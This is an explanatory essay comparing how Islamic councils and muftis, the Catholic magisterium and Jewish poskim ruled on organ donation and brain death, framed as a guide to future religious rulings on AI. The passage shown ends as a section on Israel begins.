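# How Islamic, Catholic and Jewish authorities ruled on medical technologies, and what that predicts for AI

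## Who issues religious rulings on technology, and what force they have

Muslims, Catholics and Jews have long asked their religious authorities what is permitted, and since the 1950s many of the hardest questions have come from medicine. Surgeons learned to transplant kidneys. Ventilators created a new condition, brain death, in which a patient has irreversibly lost brain function, including the drive to breathe, while a machine keeps the heart beating. In vitro fertilisation, which joins egg and sperm in a laboratory, separated conception from intercourse, and genetic tests let couples learn which diseases a child might inherit. People have since begun asking the same authorities about artificial intelligence (AI).

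A ruling is any formal answer by a religious authority on whether an act is permissible. How binding it is depends on the tradition, and sometimes on who asked. Nobody is obliged to follow advice, such as a recommendation from a panel of physicians or theologians. The state enforces a ruling only if a legislature, ministry or court has adopted it.

All three traditions must rule on technologies such as the ventilator using texts written long before they existed, and they often need medical facts to do so. *An explanation and analysis of how world religions formulate their ethical decisions* (Setta and Shemie, 2015) gives the example of death. Roman Catholics believe that a person dies when the soul leaves the body. Nobody can observe that, so the Church has to rely on physical signs, and it needs physicians to identify them.

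### Islam

Fiqh, or Islamic jurisprudence, is the human effort to work out what Islamic law requires. Sunni Muslims, the large majority, start from the Quran and the Sunna (the Prophet Muhammad's recorded words and practice), then turn to scholarly consensus and analogy. Shia jurists use a wider body of reports that includes the sayings of the Imams they regard as the Prophet's successors, and they also treat reason as a source, according to *Modern Assisted Reproductive Technologies and Bioethics in the Islamic Context*.

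A fatwa is a legal opinion from a qualified scholar or council. The scholar, called a mufti, needs good character and a command of the methods for deriving rules from the sources of Islamic law. Unless a state puts its authority behind a fatwa, Muslims are free to follow a different one. *When can Muslims withdraw or withhold life support?* (Mohiuddin, Suleman and colleagues, 2020) identifies 16 opinions on that question, eight from individual jurists and eight from councils. Nearly all allowed doctors to stop treatment under certain conditions, but one Saudi scholar, Hani al-Jubayr, did not, so a family could find support for either choice. The question put to al-Jubayr, however, concerned a patient in great pain who wanted to die.

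Many governments have their own fatwa office. Egypt's, Dar al-Ifta, dates from 1895, according to UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency. King Faisal created Saudi Arabia's Permanent Committee for Islamic Research and Fatwas by royal decree in 1971, and the Grand Mufti heads it. In the United Arab Emirates, the deputy chair of the fatwa council also runs the government's Islamic affairs authority, as the newspaper Al-Ittihad reported in *Emirates Fatwa Council Discusses Institutional Fatwas and Strategic Projects* (2026). Opinions from these offices can reach ministries easily, but they remain opinions until the state acts on them.

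In 1999 Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader and himself a jurist, issued a fatwa that permitted several infertility treatments, including some with donated eggs, sperm or embryos. *General approaches to ethical reasoning in Islamic biomedical ethics discourse* recounts that clinics acted on it and that parliament later passed a law covering only embryo donation. The fatwa also had a personal force that a Sunni opinion usually lacks, because a Shia believer who is not a jurist chooses a senior scholar and follows that scholar's rulings. Malaysia has a more direct mechanism. Under a 1993 act, a fatwa in its Federal Territories binds resident Muslims as a religious duty once the government gazette prints it.

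Councils now do much of the ruling on new questions, which jurists call *nawazil*. They use collective ijtihad, fresh legal reasoning by a group of jurists. Many regard this as more reliable than one scholar's judgement, although *Analytical Review of Contemporary Fatwas in Resolving Biomedical Issues Over Gender Ambiguity* cautions that few committees can be sure of including a jurist qualified for independent reasoning in the full classical sense.

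Two of these councils have easily confused names. The scholarly council of the Saudi-based Muslim World League sits in Mecca and dates from December 1977, according to the League's *Islamic Fiqh Council*. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy sits in Jeddah and belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of 57 states whose leaders resolved to create the academy in January 1981. A third body, the Kuwait-based Islamic Organization for Medical Sciences, brings physicians and jurists together on medical questions.

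Governments choose most of the voting members of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah. Under its statute, each member state nominates one jurist, who must specialize in fiqh and have mastered Arabic. The council may elect others, for instance from Muslim minorities in other countries, up to a third of the total. Mohiuddin and colleagues found that 43 of the 57 member states had filled their seats. Physicians, economists and other experts may join the discussion but not vote.

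The secretary general of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy drafts the agenda, a small steering group called the bureau approves it, and the secretary general then commissions research papers from members and outside experts. Members discuss the papers with their authors at the session. The chair picks a drafting committee from among the voting members, and the council votes on the text. More than half of the voting members must attend, and the text passes by a simple majority of those who vote, with the chair breaking a tie. The Academy's collection (International Islamic Fiqh Academy, 2024) contains 255 numbered resolutions up to 2023, on subjects from finance to family life.

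The International Islamic Fiqh Academy (2025) reports that its session in Doha in May 2025 had 187 papers to consider in five days. The session in Putrajaya, Malaysia, which ended on 3 December 2026, had 139 for four days. No assembly can debate 37 papers a day in much depth, so the resolutions must depend a good deal on the drafting committee. *Grand Mufti Takes Part in Drafting the Resolutions of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Malaysia* (Ali, 2026), in the Egyptian newspaper Youm7, describes the committee's task as balancing the research, the debate and the legal evidence in a text that expresses the collective view.

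The head of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, in a foreword to the 2024 collection, calls the International Islamic Fiqh Academy the primary reference on jurisprudence for member states, and the Academy's president writes that scholars around the world accept its resolutions. These are its own officers' descriptions. The Academy's statute allows the jurists to draft model laws for states to use, but no clause obliges a state to adopt anything, so adoption is a political choice. When Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, opened the Putrajaya session, he said his government wanted to draw on the jurists' fatwas and advice in dealing with new technology (Astro Awani, *Penerapan AI perlu berlandas aspek kemanusiaan, nilai dan etika*, 2026).

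Member states also have political influence over the International Islamic Fiqh Academy. Under its statute, the Academy is meant to be independent of them, but they nominate its jurists and pay its budget, and their foreign ministers can amend the statute. After its membership was suspended in 2011, Syria took no part for 15 years, until it returned at Putrajaya (Ibrahim 2026, *Syria returns to International Islamic Fiqh Academy after 15 years*).

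These resolutions rely on a few recurring principles. Outside worship, most jurists presume that a thing is permissible until evidence shows otherwise, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants a ban. Necessity can permit what the law forbids. A starving person, for example, may eat forbidden meat, but only as much as survival requires. Public benefit (*maslaha*) lets jurists weigh the welfare of the community where the texts give no ruling. They test the result against the aims of Islamic law, which *Mapping out the Trajectory of Islamic Perspectives on Neuroethics* lists as the preservation of religion, life, lineage, intellect and wealth.

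Lineage has the least obvious connection with technology, but it matters a great deal in what follows. Descent determines whom a Muslim may marry and who inherits, so jurists look hard at any technique that blurs a child's parentage. Nursing another woman's infant also creates kinship in Islamic law, which bars certain marriages later. The Doha agenda therefore included the question of feeding premature babies milk from unknown mothers, which most hospitals would treat as a question of nutrition and hygiene.

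### Catholicism

Catholic teaching authority, called the magisterium, belongs to a single hierarchy of the pope and the bishops. A pope teaches through encyclicals (letters to the whole Church), other formal documents and speeches. The doctrinal office, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith (called the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith until 2022), issues teaching documents with the pope's approval.

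Catholics owe these documents different degrees of assent. Church law requires the assent of faith for what the Church teaches as revealed by God, and firm acceptance of whatever else it teaches definitively. For the rest of a pope's teaching on faith and morals, which includes most of what popes have taught about medical technology, canon 752 of the 1983 Code asks for "religious submission of the intellect and will". This means Catholics should sincerely accept the teaching and try to live by it, although the Church could still refine it. *Lumen Gentium* (1964), a document of the Second Vatican Council, tells readers to judge a pope's intention by the kind of document, how often he repeats a teaching and his manner of speaking. An encyclical therefore has more authority than an address to a medical congress, but the Church has no official scale for how much more.

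*Donum Veritatis* (1990), the doctrinal office's instruction on the work of theologians, states that the office's documents share in the pope's ordinary teaching when he expressly approves them. It acknowledges that some of the Church's past interventions on debatable questions had shortcomings. It allows theologians to raise difficulties with the authorities, but not to campaign against a teaching in the press.

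The Pontifical Academies only advise. Pius XI refounded the Pontifical Academy of Sciences in 1936, and John Paul II created the Pontifical Academy for Life in 1994. Popes appoint the members, some of whom are not Catholic, and neither body's statements are binding. A pope may reject expert advice. Paul VI kept the prohibition on contraception in *Humanae Vitae* (1968), although most members of the commission that had studied the question for him favoured a change.

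Bishops' conferences, the national assemblies of bishops, have teaching authority of their own under narrow conditions. John Paul II's *Apostolos Suos* (1998) requires a conference's doctrinal declaration to have either a unanimous vote or a two-thirds majority with Vatican approval. Conferences also write practical rules. The United States bishops' health care directives, which Catholic hospitals are required to adopt as policy, probably affect more patients than many encyclicals do.

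These Catholic bodies teach what they hold to be moral truth for everyone, and are not legal councils like the one in Jeddah. The Church attaches legal penalties to only a few medical acts, chiefly abortion. The bodies belong in the comparison because Catholics take their documents as answers to the same practical question of whether an act is permitted. Sometimes the documents also take the question-and-answer form that muftis and rabbis use. In 2007, for example, the doctrinal office replied to written questions from the United States bishops about feeding tubes for patients in a vegetative state, with a short answer to each question and a commentary.

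Catholic reasoning starts from natural law, the view that people can work out by reason what is good for beings like themselves, and that some acts contradict those goods whatever their results. It also relies on human dignity, the principle that each person has a worth that does not depend on abilities or age, and that nobody may use a person merely as a means. Catholic moralists therefore look first at the act itself. If they judge it wrong by nature, need cannot make it right, and this is where their method differs most from the Islamic rule of necessity.

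### Judaism

Setta and Shemie point out that no single body speaks for all Jews, or even for any one of the three largest movements, Orthodox, Conservative and Reform. Halakha, Jewish religious law, develops through rabbis' answers to questions. A rabbi who finds a question too hard may take it to a posek, a rabbi whose decisions others follow. A posek's standing comes from his learning and from other rabbis' willingness to rely on him, not from an appointment. In his written answer, called a responsum, he reasons from earlier authorities to a conclusion, and later rabbis cite the responsum much as lawyers cite precedent. Moshe Feinstein in New York and Eliezer Waldenberg in Jerusalem wrote many of the twentieth century's best-known responsa on medicine.

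Orthodox Jews hold that halakha (Jewish religious law) comes from God and binds them, but they look to their own rabbi to apply it, so neighbours can follow different rulings. Most Haredi (strictly observant Orthodox) Jews follow their own poskim, rabbis who rule on questions of halakha, and pay little attention to national rabbinical bodies. These bodies also sometimes decline to rule. In January 2011 the Rabbinical Council of America, a union of Modern Orthodox rabbis, left its members to choose between two definitions of death.

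The Chief Rabbinate of Israel is the closest Judaism has to an official authority. It is a state institution led by two chief rabbis, one Ashkenazi and one Sephardi. Israeli law gives the rabbinate and the state's rabbinical courts power over Jewish marriage and divorce, but hospitals have to follow the rabbinate's opinions on medicine only if the health ministry or the Knesset, Israel's parliament, makes them law.

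Conservative Jews also regard halakha as binding, but believe that human interpreters continue to develop it. Their Committee on Jewish Law and Standards has 25 voting members, and six votes are enough to make a responsum a valid position, so the committee can approve contradictory answers, as it did on homosexuality on a single day in December 2006. Each congregation's rabbi then chooses among them. Reform Judaism leaves the final decision to the individual. A committee of its North American rabbis publishes responsa, but for a Reform Jew a rabbi's view is one consideration among several.

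Saving life is the strongest argument in Jewish law (halakha). It overrides nearly every commandment; the main exceptions are the bans on murder, idolatry and certain sexual relations. In the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, rescuers dig for a person trapped under a collapsed building even on the Sabbath, when Jews may not work. Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, explained that they should uncover the victim's nose and stop if there is no breath.

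Feinstein and others reasoned by analogy from that old case that breathing decides whether a person is alive, and applied this to patients on ventilators. J. David Bleich, an American Orthodox rabbi, read many of the same authorities, gave weight to passages about the pulse, and concluded that a person whose heart still beats is alive. Both arguments are competent by the tradition's standards, because the requirement to reason from precedent does not determine which precedent fits a machine.

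### Who decides, and who can overrule

| Who decides | Whom the decision binds | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| A mufti | Those who choose to follow him | Nobody; other muftis may dissent, and a state may legislate otherwise |
| International Islamic Fiqh Academy | No person or state automatically | Its own council, by a later resolution |
| The pope and the doctrinal office | All Catholics, in differing degrees | The pope or a successor, except on definitive teaching |
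| Pontifical Academies | Nobody | The pope and the doctrinal office |
| A posek | Those who ask him and communities that accept him | Nobody; other poskim may dissent |
| Chief Rabbinate of Israel | Jews in Israel, where state law gives it power | The Knesset and the Supreme Court, on its legal powers |
| Conservative and Reform committees | Few directly; they offer answers to rabbis and individuals | The congregation's rabbi (Conservative) or the individual (Reform) |

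## Organ transplantation: from objections to conditional permission

Transplants raise different religious difficulties depending on whether the donor is living or dead. A living donor accepts a wound that does her own body no good, while all three traditions require the living to treat a corpse with respect and bury it. The test cases became kidneys from living donors and corneas, the clear front layer of the eye, from the dead. Surgeons were grafting corneas decades before the first lasting success with a kidney, which came in Boston in December 1954 when a man gave one to his identical twin.

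### Catholicism: mutilation and charity

Catholic moralists hold that a person administers his body but does not own it. He may give up a part to save the whole, for example by having a gangrenous leg removed. Theologians call this the principle of totality. The American Jesuit Gerald Kelly (1955), in *Pope Pius XII and the Principle of Totality*, traced it from Thomas Aquinas, who applied it to diseased limbs, to the seventeenth-century theologian Juan de Lugo, who extended it to healthy ones, discussing a man whom a tyrant orders to cut off his own hand or die. The best-known wording of the principle is in Pius XI's encyclical on marriage, *Casti Connubii* (1930), which forbids people to destroy or mutilate parts of their bodies unless nothing else can secure the good of the whole body.

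Taken literally, this rule forbids a living person to give a kidney, because the operation does not benefit the donor's body. B. J. Cunningham, a priest, argued otherwise in a dissertation at the Catholic University in Washington in 1944, ten years before the Boston operation. He had few medical cases to draw on, one of which was an ovarian graft between two sisters with opposite menstrual disorders.

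Cunningham's supporters argued from charity, in the theological sense of love for one's neighbour. Because human beings share one nature, they said, a neighbour is "another self", and a person may do for a neighbour what he may do for himself in similar circumstances. They also pointed out that every moralist already allowed a person to give blood and skin, and even to risk his life to save someone else, which is more than losing a kidney. John Connery, another Jesuit, added that a mother may have a caesarean section, a serious wound, purely for her baby's sake. From the start, the supporters required that the benefit to the recipient be proportionate, and that the donor not run a great risk of death or completely lose an important function.

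Some writers argued that if a man may sacrifice a hand for his body, he may sacrifice a kidney for humanity, since he is a member of that larger body. Pius XII rejected this. He had watched totalitarian states treat citizens as parts to be used, and he insisted that the principle of totality covers only a physical organism, whose parts exist for the whole. Society, he held, is a community of persons and has no claim on their organs. In 1952 he added that a hand or an eye has no purpose outside its organism. Opponents of transplantation, among them the Jesuit Marcelino Zalba and the Dominican L. Bender, thought such statements settled the question. Kelly disagreed, though he conceded that any supporter who ignored these passages "is playing the ostrich". He thought Pius XII was attacking totalitarian ideas of society and did not have transplants in mind.

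The main question was whether removing a healthy organ is wrong in itself, in which case no motive could justify it. Kelly (1956), in *The Morality of Mutilation*, replied that calling it wrong in itself assumes the point in dispute. Everyone agreed that surgeons may sometimes remove part of a body, so mutilation, unlike blasphemy, could not be wrong in every case, and moralists had to work out its limits. He suggested that the old rule, which allowed mutilation only for the patient's own good, was a practical rule for ordinary cases, framed before anyone knew that an organ could work in another person's body.

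Kelly counted about as many defenders as opponents of letting living people donate one of a pair of organs, and he rated the view that it was permissible "solidly probable". In Catholic moral theology, a person may act on a solidly probable opinion even if respected theologians disagree, so donors could go ahead while the debate continued.

Cornea donation was much less contentious. Carlo Gnocchi, an Italian priest who ran a charity for children, asked doctors to remove his corneas after his death. He died in early 1956, and two young patients in the charity's care recovered their sight. On 14 May 1956 the pope addressed an association of cornea donors. Pius XII (1956) explained in *Discours du Pape Pie XII à l'Association des Donneurs de Cornée* that a corpse no longer has rights and its eyes no longer serve it, so taking the cornea deprives nobody of anything. But he added that the body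 once housed an immortal soul and awaits resurrection, so doctors may not handle it as a mere thing or an animal carcass. He therefore required doctors to establish death first and obtain the agreement of those responsible for the body, usually the relatives. Hospitals could not automatically use the bodies of poor patients while sparing those of richer ones. Campaigners should not normally present donation as a duty. He said that a donor who refuses compensation deserves credit, but that one who accepts it does not necessarily do wrong.

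The pope said expressly that he would not discuss living donors that day. Kelly took this as a sign that the question was still open, since a pope who thought his teaching already ruled out such transplants would have had no reason to leave them out. The inference is reasonable, but the same address restated the principle of totality at length, which opponents could take as support.

No pope chose between the two camps' theories, but official teaching came to include the permission. By 1992 it was in the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of doctrine. Rome revised paragraph 2296 five years later. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith listed the changes in its *List of Catechism Changes* (1997), dated 8 September. The next day, the Vatican's news service printed the old and new wording side by side in a bulletin preserved in Katolsk.no's *Changes to Definitive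 Edition of Catechism* (1997).

| Point | 1992 text | 1997 text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the donor | Must be proportionate to the good sought for the recipient | The same |
| Merit | Transplants "can be meritorious" | Donation after death is "noble and meritorious", and the Church encourages it |
| Consent | Informed consent of the donor or a legitimate representative | Explicit consent of the donor or a proxy |
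| Absolute limit | Nobody may directly cause a disabling mutilation or a death, even to delay other deaths | The same |

The word "disabling" matters most for living donors. It limits the old ban on mutilation to injuries that take away a function, much as Cunningham's supporters had proposed. The new wording on consent is stricter than that of Pius XII, who had accepted that relatives might agree "expressly or tacitly", and it fits awkwardly with laws that presume consent unless a person has opted out.

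The permission still had a serious Catholic critic in Stephen Torraco, a priest who taught theology in Massachusetts. In *Veritatis Splendor and the Ethics of Organ Transplants*, Torraco (1997) noted that John Paul II's 1993 encyclical had repeated a list of intrinsically evil acts, which a good motive cannot justify, and that the list included mutilation. He also criticized the test in the American bishops' health care directives, which allow living donation if it does not seriously impair an essential function. He thought this test indirectly reintroduced the principle of totality. His reading of the encyclical is doubtful, because the list groups mutilation with torture and attempts to coerce the spirit, which suggests injury to an unwilling victim. His stronger complaint was that popes kept praising the donor's charity without explaining why the surgery itself is acceptable.

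Popes since then have worried more about the trade in organs. In his March 2026 *Audience with participants in the Meeting organized by the National Transplant Centre*, Leo XIV repeated the Church's praise for donation, warned against turning the body into a commodity, and recalled Pope Francis's view that donation must remain free of charge. Over seventy years, Catholic teaching became more permissive about living donors and less tolerant of payment.

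### Islam: the body as a trust

Muslim objections started from the honour that God has given the human body, alive or dead. In a well-known hadith (a report of the Prophet's words), Muhammad likened breaking a dead person's bone to breaking it in life. In *Organ Donation and Transplantation in Islam*, the British jurist Mohammed Zubair Butt lists the other classical objections: the bans on mutilation and on altering God's creation, the ritual impurity of a severed body part, and hadiths that forbid women to lengthen their hair with someone else's. Some jurists feared that permission would lead to a trade in organs. Others held that nobody can donate what belongs to God. Many believers had a more immediate worry about the resurrection. Aasi's *Islamic Legal and Ethical Views on Organ Transplantation and Donation* explains that Muslims expect to be resurrected bodily, and that their own limbs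 and organs will then testify about them.

Jurists who favoured transplantation relied mainly on necessity and on the rule that a person facing two harms should choose the lesser. They also drew on medieval debates about whether to cut open a dead woman to save a living child in her womb, whether to open a corpse to recover a jewel its owner had swallowed, and whether a starving man may eat human flesh. The schools of law had disagreed about these cases, so modern opponents could cite the stricter answers.

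Corneas were again the first transplants allowed. In 1959 the muftis of Egypt and Tunisia permitted surgeons to take them from the dead, according to *Organ transplantation*, a survey of Sunni opinion. Malaysia's national fatwa committee permitted the transfer of eyes and hearts from the dead at its first conference, on 23 and 24 June 1970, according to the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office. Saudi Arabia's highest religious body, the Council of Senior Scholars, issued a fatwa in 1982 allowing transplants from both dead and living donors, the Saudi Gazette reported. Another Saudi Gazette article credits a similar permission to the Supreme Judiciary Council in 1978. These may be separate decisions, or a single decision that a speaker misdated.

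The most detailed early ruling came from Jeddah. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *A Human receiving the Organs of another Human, Dead or Alive* (1988) is resolution 26, which the council passed at its session of 6 to 11 February 1988. Its members first sorted transplants by source and by the kind of organ, and then ruled on each type:

- A surgeon may move tissue from one part of a patient's body to another if the benefit outweighs the harm.
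- A legally competent person may give tissue that renews itself, such as blood and skin.
- Surgeons may reuse healthy tissue from an organ that they had to remove because of disease, such as the cornea of a diseased eye.
- Nobody may give an organ that he needs to stay alive, such as the heart, or one whose loss would deprive him of a primary function, such as the corneas of both eyes.
- Surgeons may take an organ from a dead person if it keeps the recipient alive or restores a primary function. The deceased must have agreed in life, or the heirs must agree afterwards. The authorities may consent for a body that nobody can identify or that has no heirs.
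- Nobody may sell an organ.

The council left more questions open than later summaries suggest. It postponed decisions on organs whose removal deprives the donor of only part of a primary function, and on whether a recipient may spend money to find an organ or give the donor a voluntary gift in thanks. A single kidney from a living donor fits none of the categories the council clearly ruled on, because it does not grow back, yet the donor can live without it and keeps most of the function. The council listed kidneys when it classified organs but never mentioned them in its rulings.

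Other authorities were less hesitant. *Organ Transplant in Islam*, a collection by Singapore's Islamic council, Muis, includes a fatwa that allows a living person to give a kidney if he consents and the operation is likely to succeed. It also quotes Yusuf al-Qaradawi, an Egyptian-born scholar with a very large following, who allowed a person to donate a healthy kidney to someone with kidney disease. In March 1990 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy returned to some of the questions it had left open. Its *Fetus as a Source of Organ Transplantation* (1990) forbids using fetuses as a source of organs except in certain cases. At the same session the academy forbade transplants of testicles and ovaries, because they continue to transmit the donor's hereditary traits and so confuse lineage.

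These councils did not persuade everyone. In Egypt, the popular television preacher Muhammad Mitwalli al-Sha'rawi argued in the late 1980s that the body belongs to God and that nobody may give any of it away. The state mufti at the time, Muhammad Sayyid Tantawi, permitted donation, but al-Sha'rawi was far better known. In South Asia, much of the resistance came from scholars of the Deobandi school, a Sunni movement named after a seminary in northern India. Muhammad Shafi, Pakistan's leading Deobandi mufti until his death in 1976, rejected human organ transplants as an offence against human dignity.

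Migrants took this disagreement to Britain where, according to Butt, about 65 per cent of mosques belong to the Deobandi movement or its rival, the Barelwi movement. The Muslim Law (Shariah) Council in Britain allowed organ transplantation in a 1995 fatwa, and the European Council for Fatwa and Research took up the subject in 2000. But the British council had no obvious Deobandi member, and the European one had little influence on either movement. For 22 years Butt told people who asked him that scholars differed and they could choose an opinion. Amjid Ali, who led the health service's work with Muslims on organ donation and had spent more than 23 years on dialysis before a nephew gave him a kidney, pressed Butt for a better answer. Butt had joined several attempts at a collective ruling, but none produced one, and in 2019 he published his own.

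Butt's fatwa is useful because he criticises arguments on his own side. The 1995 council had claimed that Islam obliges the sick to seek treatment. Butt replies that most jurists in all four Sunni schools consider treatment merely permitted or preferable unless it is almost certain to work, which a transplant is not. He takes a middle position on whether people own their bodies. Both the person and God have a right in the body, and jurists understand God's right as the public interest. The person may decide what to do with the body until the two rights conflict. Donation that serves the public interest and helps the recipient more than it harms the donor is therefore not forbidden merely because people do not own their bodies. He calls this opinion tentative and adds that the scholars who reviewed it may not agree with it. The Fiqh Council of North America reached a similar position in 2018,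 permitting donation in principle from the living and the dead, on conditions.

In *The moral code in Islam and organ donation in Western countries* (2014), Rady and Verheijde, researchers in critical care and rehabilitation at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, accuse Muslim advocates of donation of bending scripture to suit transplant medicine. Most of their case concerns how doctors determine death, but one point applies to any donation. Advocates often cite the Quranic verse that whoever saves a life saves all mankind. The full verse first condemns killing, and Rady and Verheijde infer that avoiding harm ranks above doing good. That is a sound reason for caution about donors who might still be alive, but a weak objection to donation by a willing person who will recover from the operation. They also cite a survey of 675 Muslims in Western countries, in which 76.5 per cent named the interpretation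 of scripture as a main constraint on donating. Most of the councils had already permitted donation by then, so their rulings had evidently not settled the matter for ordinary believers.

### Judaism: three duties to the dead

Jewish law forbids disfiguring a corpse or deriving benefit from it, and requires the family to bury it without delay. Rabbis base the duty of prompt burial on Deuteronomy 21, which requires even an executed criminal to be buried the same day. Taking a cornea appears to break all three rules, since the surgeon cuts the body, the recipient benefits, and part of the body is not buried.

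The duty to save life overrides each of these rules, so rabbis mainly had to decide when a life is really at stake. Their chief precedent was a responsum by Ezekiel Landau, the eighteenth-century rabbi of Prague. Correspondents in London had asked him whether doctors could dissect a man who had died after an operation for bladder stones, in order to learn how to treat others. Landau answered that saving life would justify the dissection only if another patient with the disease were present, because otherwise the benefit was speculative.

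Landau's condition is easy to meet when a named patient is waiting for a kidney and harder when doctors want to stock an eye bank. Many later poskim concluded that, with long waiting lists and fast communication, a patient is always effectively present. Corneas posed a further problem, because blindness does not usually kill. In the 1950s Isser Yehuda Unterman, who later became Ashkenazi chief rabbi of Israel, argued that blind people run a higher risk of fatal accidents, so restoring sight can count as saving life. He also argued that a graft comes alive again in the recipient, so nobody is benefiting from the dead and there is nothing left to bury. Not every posek accepted this reasoning.

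Living donation raises the questions of whether a person may wound himself and whether he may endanger his life for someone else's, but the rules about corpses don't apply. Rabbis had a close precedent. David ibn Zimra, a sixteenth-century authority in Egypt known as the Radbaz, considered a man whom a ruler tells to give up a limb or see another Jew killed, whereas the tyrant in de Lugo's case threatened the man himself. The Radbaz ruled that nobody is obliged to make the sacrifice. A man who does so is pious, but if it endangers his life, he is a "pious fool".

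Modern rabbinic authorities applied this to kidneys and disagreed mostly about the medical facts. Moshe Feinstein held that a person may accept some risk to save another from certain death, though he need not. Eliezer Waldenberg would allow kidney donation only if doctors could say it did not endanger the donor. Ovadia Yosef, Sephardi chief rabbi of Israel from 1973 to 1983, accepted surgeons' reports that the risk was small and praised donation as a great good deed. Because the rabbis' reasoning depended on the danger to the donor, safer surgery strengthened the case for permission without any change in the law.

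The other Jewish movements went further on donation after death. A Reform responsum accepted surgical transplants in 1968. In 1995 the Conservative movement's law committee approved a responsum that makes donation after death an obligation, on the ground that the duty to save life does not permit refusal.

### One kidney, judged in each tradition

Suppose a healthy 40-year-old woman offers a kidney to her brother, who depends on dialysis. Her surgeons expect her to live normally with one kidney, though she has a small chance of dying in the operation. She is not being paid.

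A Catholic moralist judging whether a woman may give a kidney to her brother looks at the act before the motive. The operation is not a disabling mutilation, because she will keep her kidney function. The principle of totality cannot justify it, because her own body gains nothing, so the moralist turns to charity and compares her risk with her brother's likely benefit. If the comparison is favourable and she has consented freely and explicitly, she may donate. The Church regards her gift as generous but does not require it.

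A mufti asked whether a woman may donate a kidney to her sick brother considers whether necessity or benefit can lift the presumption against cutting a healthy body. Her brother's illness creates the need, and donating would harm her less than going without the kidney would harm him. She must be a competent adult and must not sell the kidney. The 1988 resolution alone would not give the mufti a definite answer, because the council postponed the question of partial loss of function. He would have to look to the Saudi fatwa of 1982, to al-Qaradawi or to his own reasoning. A mufti who follows Muhammad Shafi would not permit the donation.

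When a woman asks whether she may give her brother a kidney, a posek (an authority who rules on questions of Jewish law) first asks whether the brother's life is in danger. Kidney failure is fatal without treatment, and patients on dialysis die sooner than those with a transplant, so most would say yes. He then asks doctors about the danger to her. If it is small, he tells her that she may donate and that donating would be admirable, but that she is free to refuse. Her family may not pressure her by claiming that Jewish law compels her.

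The answers differ more if she offers the cornea of a healthy eye instead. The Catholic moralist would probably call the loss of sight in one eye disabling. The 1988 resolution forbids giving both corneas, but giving one falls under the postponed question. A posek would find it hard to justify injuring a healthy eye when the patient's life is not in immediate danger. The case is almost entirely theoretical, as Kelly remarked in 1955, because surgeons can take corneas from the dead.

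## Brain death: how the first rulings were made, 1957 to 2000

Before hospitals had mechanical ventilators, breathing and heartbeat stopped within minutes of each other, so nobody had to choose which one marked death. Breathing depends on signals from the brainstem, the lowest part of the brain, but the heart produces its own beat and can continue for some time without the brain if its blood carries enough oxygen. Ventilators kept the blood oxygenated, so a patient with a destroyed brainstem could be warm and have a pulse, with no prospect of ever breathing unaided.

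### An anaesthetist's questions to Pius XII

Bruno Haid, head of the anaesthesia section at the university surgical clinic in Innsbruck, described such patients to the pope. A ventilator sometimes improved the condition of patients with severe head injuries so quickly that their families began to hope. If the improvement stopped and only the machine kept the patient going, the family might press the doctor to remove it and let the "virtually dead" patient die in peace. Haid asked whether he had to ventilate hopeless cases, whether he was allowed to stop ventilation before the patient's circulation stopped, and whether a deeply unconscious patient whose blood moved only because of the machine was already dead.

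On 24 November, in *Discurso del Santo Padre Pío XII sobre tres cuestiones de moral médica*, Pius XII (1957) answered the questions about treatment by distinguishing ordinary from extraordinary means of preserving life. He said people must use ordinary means, which are those that impose no extraordinary burden on themselves or others in their circumstances. Ventilating a hopeless patient went beyond ordinary means. The doctor could do it if the patient had authorised it, even implicitly, but he did not have to, and the family could lawfully ask him to stop. Stopping was not euthanasia, the pope said, because it caused death only indirectly. But if the patient had not yet received the last rites, the doctor should keep the ventilator running until a priest had given them.

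The last rites also gave priests a reason to ask when death occurs, since the Church gives sacraments only to the living. If doctors judged that the soul had certainly left the body, anointing the patient would be invalid, even if some organs still worked. If the doctors remained unsure, the priest could anoint conditionally.

In answer to Haid's question about death, the pope said that doctors, and anaesthetists in particular, should clearly define death and its moment. No religious or moral principle could establish the fact in an individual case, so the matter lay outside the Church's competence. In doubtful cases, he said, doctors should presume that the patient is alive, because life is a fundamental right and anyone who says it has ended must prove it. He also thought there were general grounds for believing that human life continues as long as its vital functions are evident, even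 with artificial help. He distinguished these functions from the mere life of organs, but did not say which of the two a heartbeat on a ventilator was. Catholics who accepted brain death and those who rejected it could therefore both quote him.

Transplants did not come into the address. Whatever doctors decided about the moment of death, no other patient was waiting for the result.

### Heart transplants and the Harvard criteria

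In December 1967, Christiaan Barnard transplanted a human heart in Cape Town. His patient lived for 18 days. A transplant requires a heart that is still beating or has only just stopped, so anyone who believed that life lasts as long as the heartbeat could accuse the surgeon of killing the donor.

In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors treat a patient in irreversible coma as dead. The patient had to be unresponsive, with no movement, no reflexes and no breathing without the ventilator. A flat electroencephalogram (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) served as confirmation. Doctors had to repeat the tests after 24 hours and rule out drugs and low body temperature, which can imitate the condition. *Medical Experts & Islamic Scholars Deliberating over Brain Death* (Padela, Shanawani and Arozullah, 2011) notes that the chairman, the anaesthetist Henry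 Beecher, was already known for exposing abuses in medical experiments, and that the committee never made clear whether it was proposing a new way to diagnose death or a new definition of it.

In 1981 a US presidential commission helped draft a model law, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, which gave lawmakers a clearer definition. Under it, a person is dead when either the circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, including the brainstem, have irreversibly ceased. Many doctors thought the loss of the brainstem was enough, because without it a person can neither breathe nor be conscious, while some philosophers considered only the parts of the brain that produce thought and personality. According to Padela and colleagues, most hospital protocols test only the brainstem, even where the law refers to the whole brain. So when religious authorities asked their medical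 advisers about "brain death" in the 1980s, the term had more than one meaning.

### Israel: proof that breathing will not return

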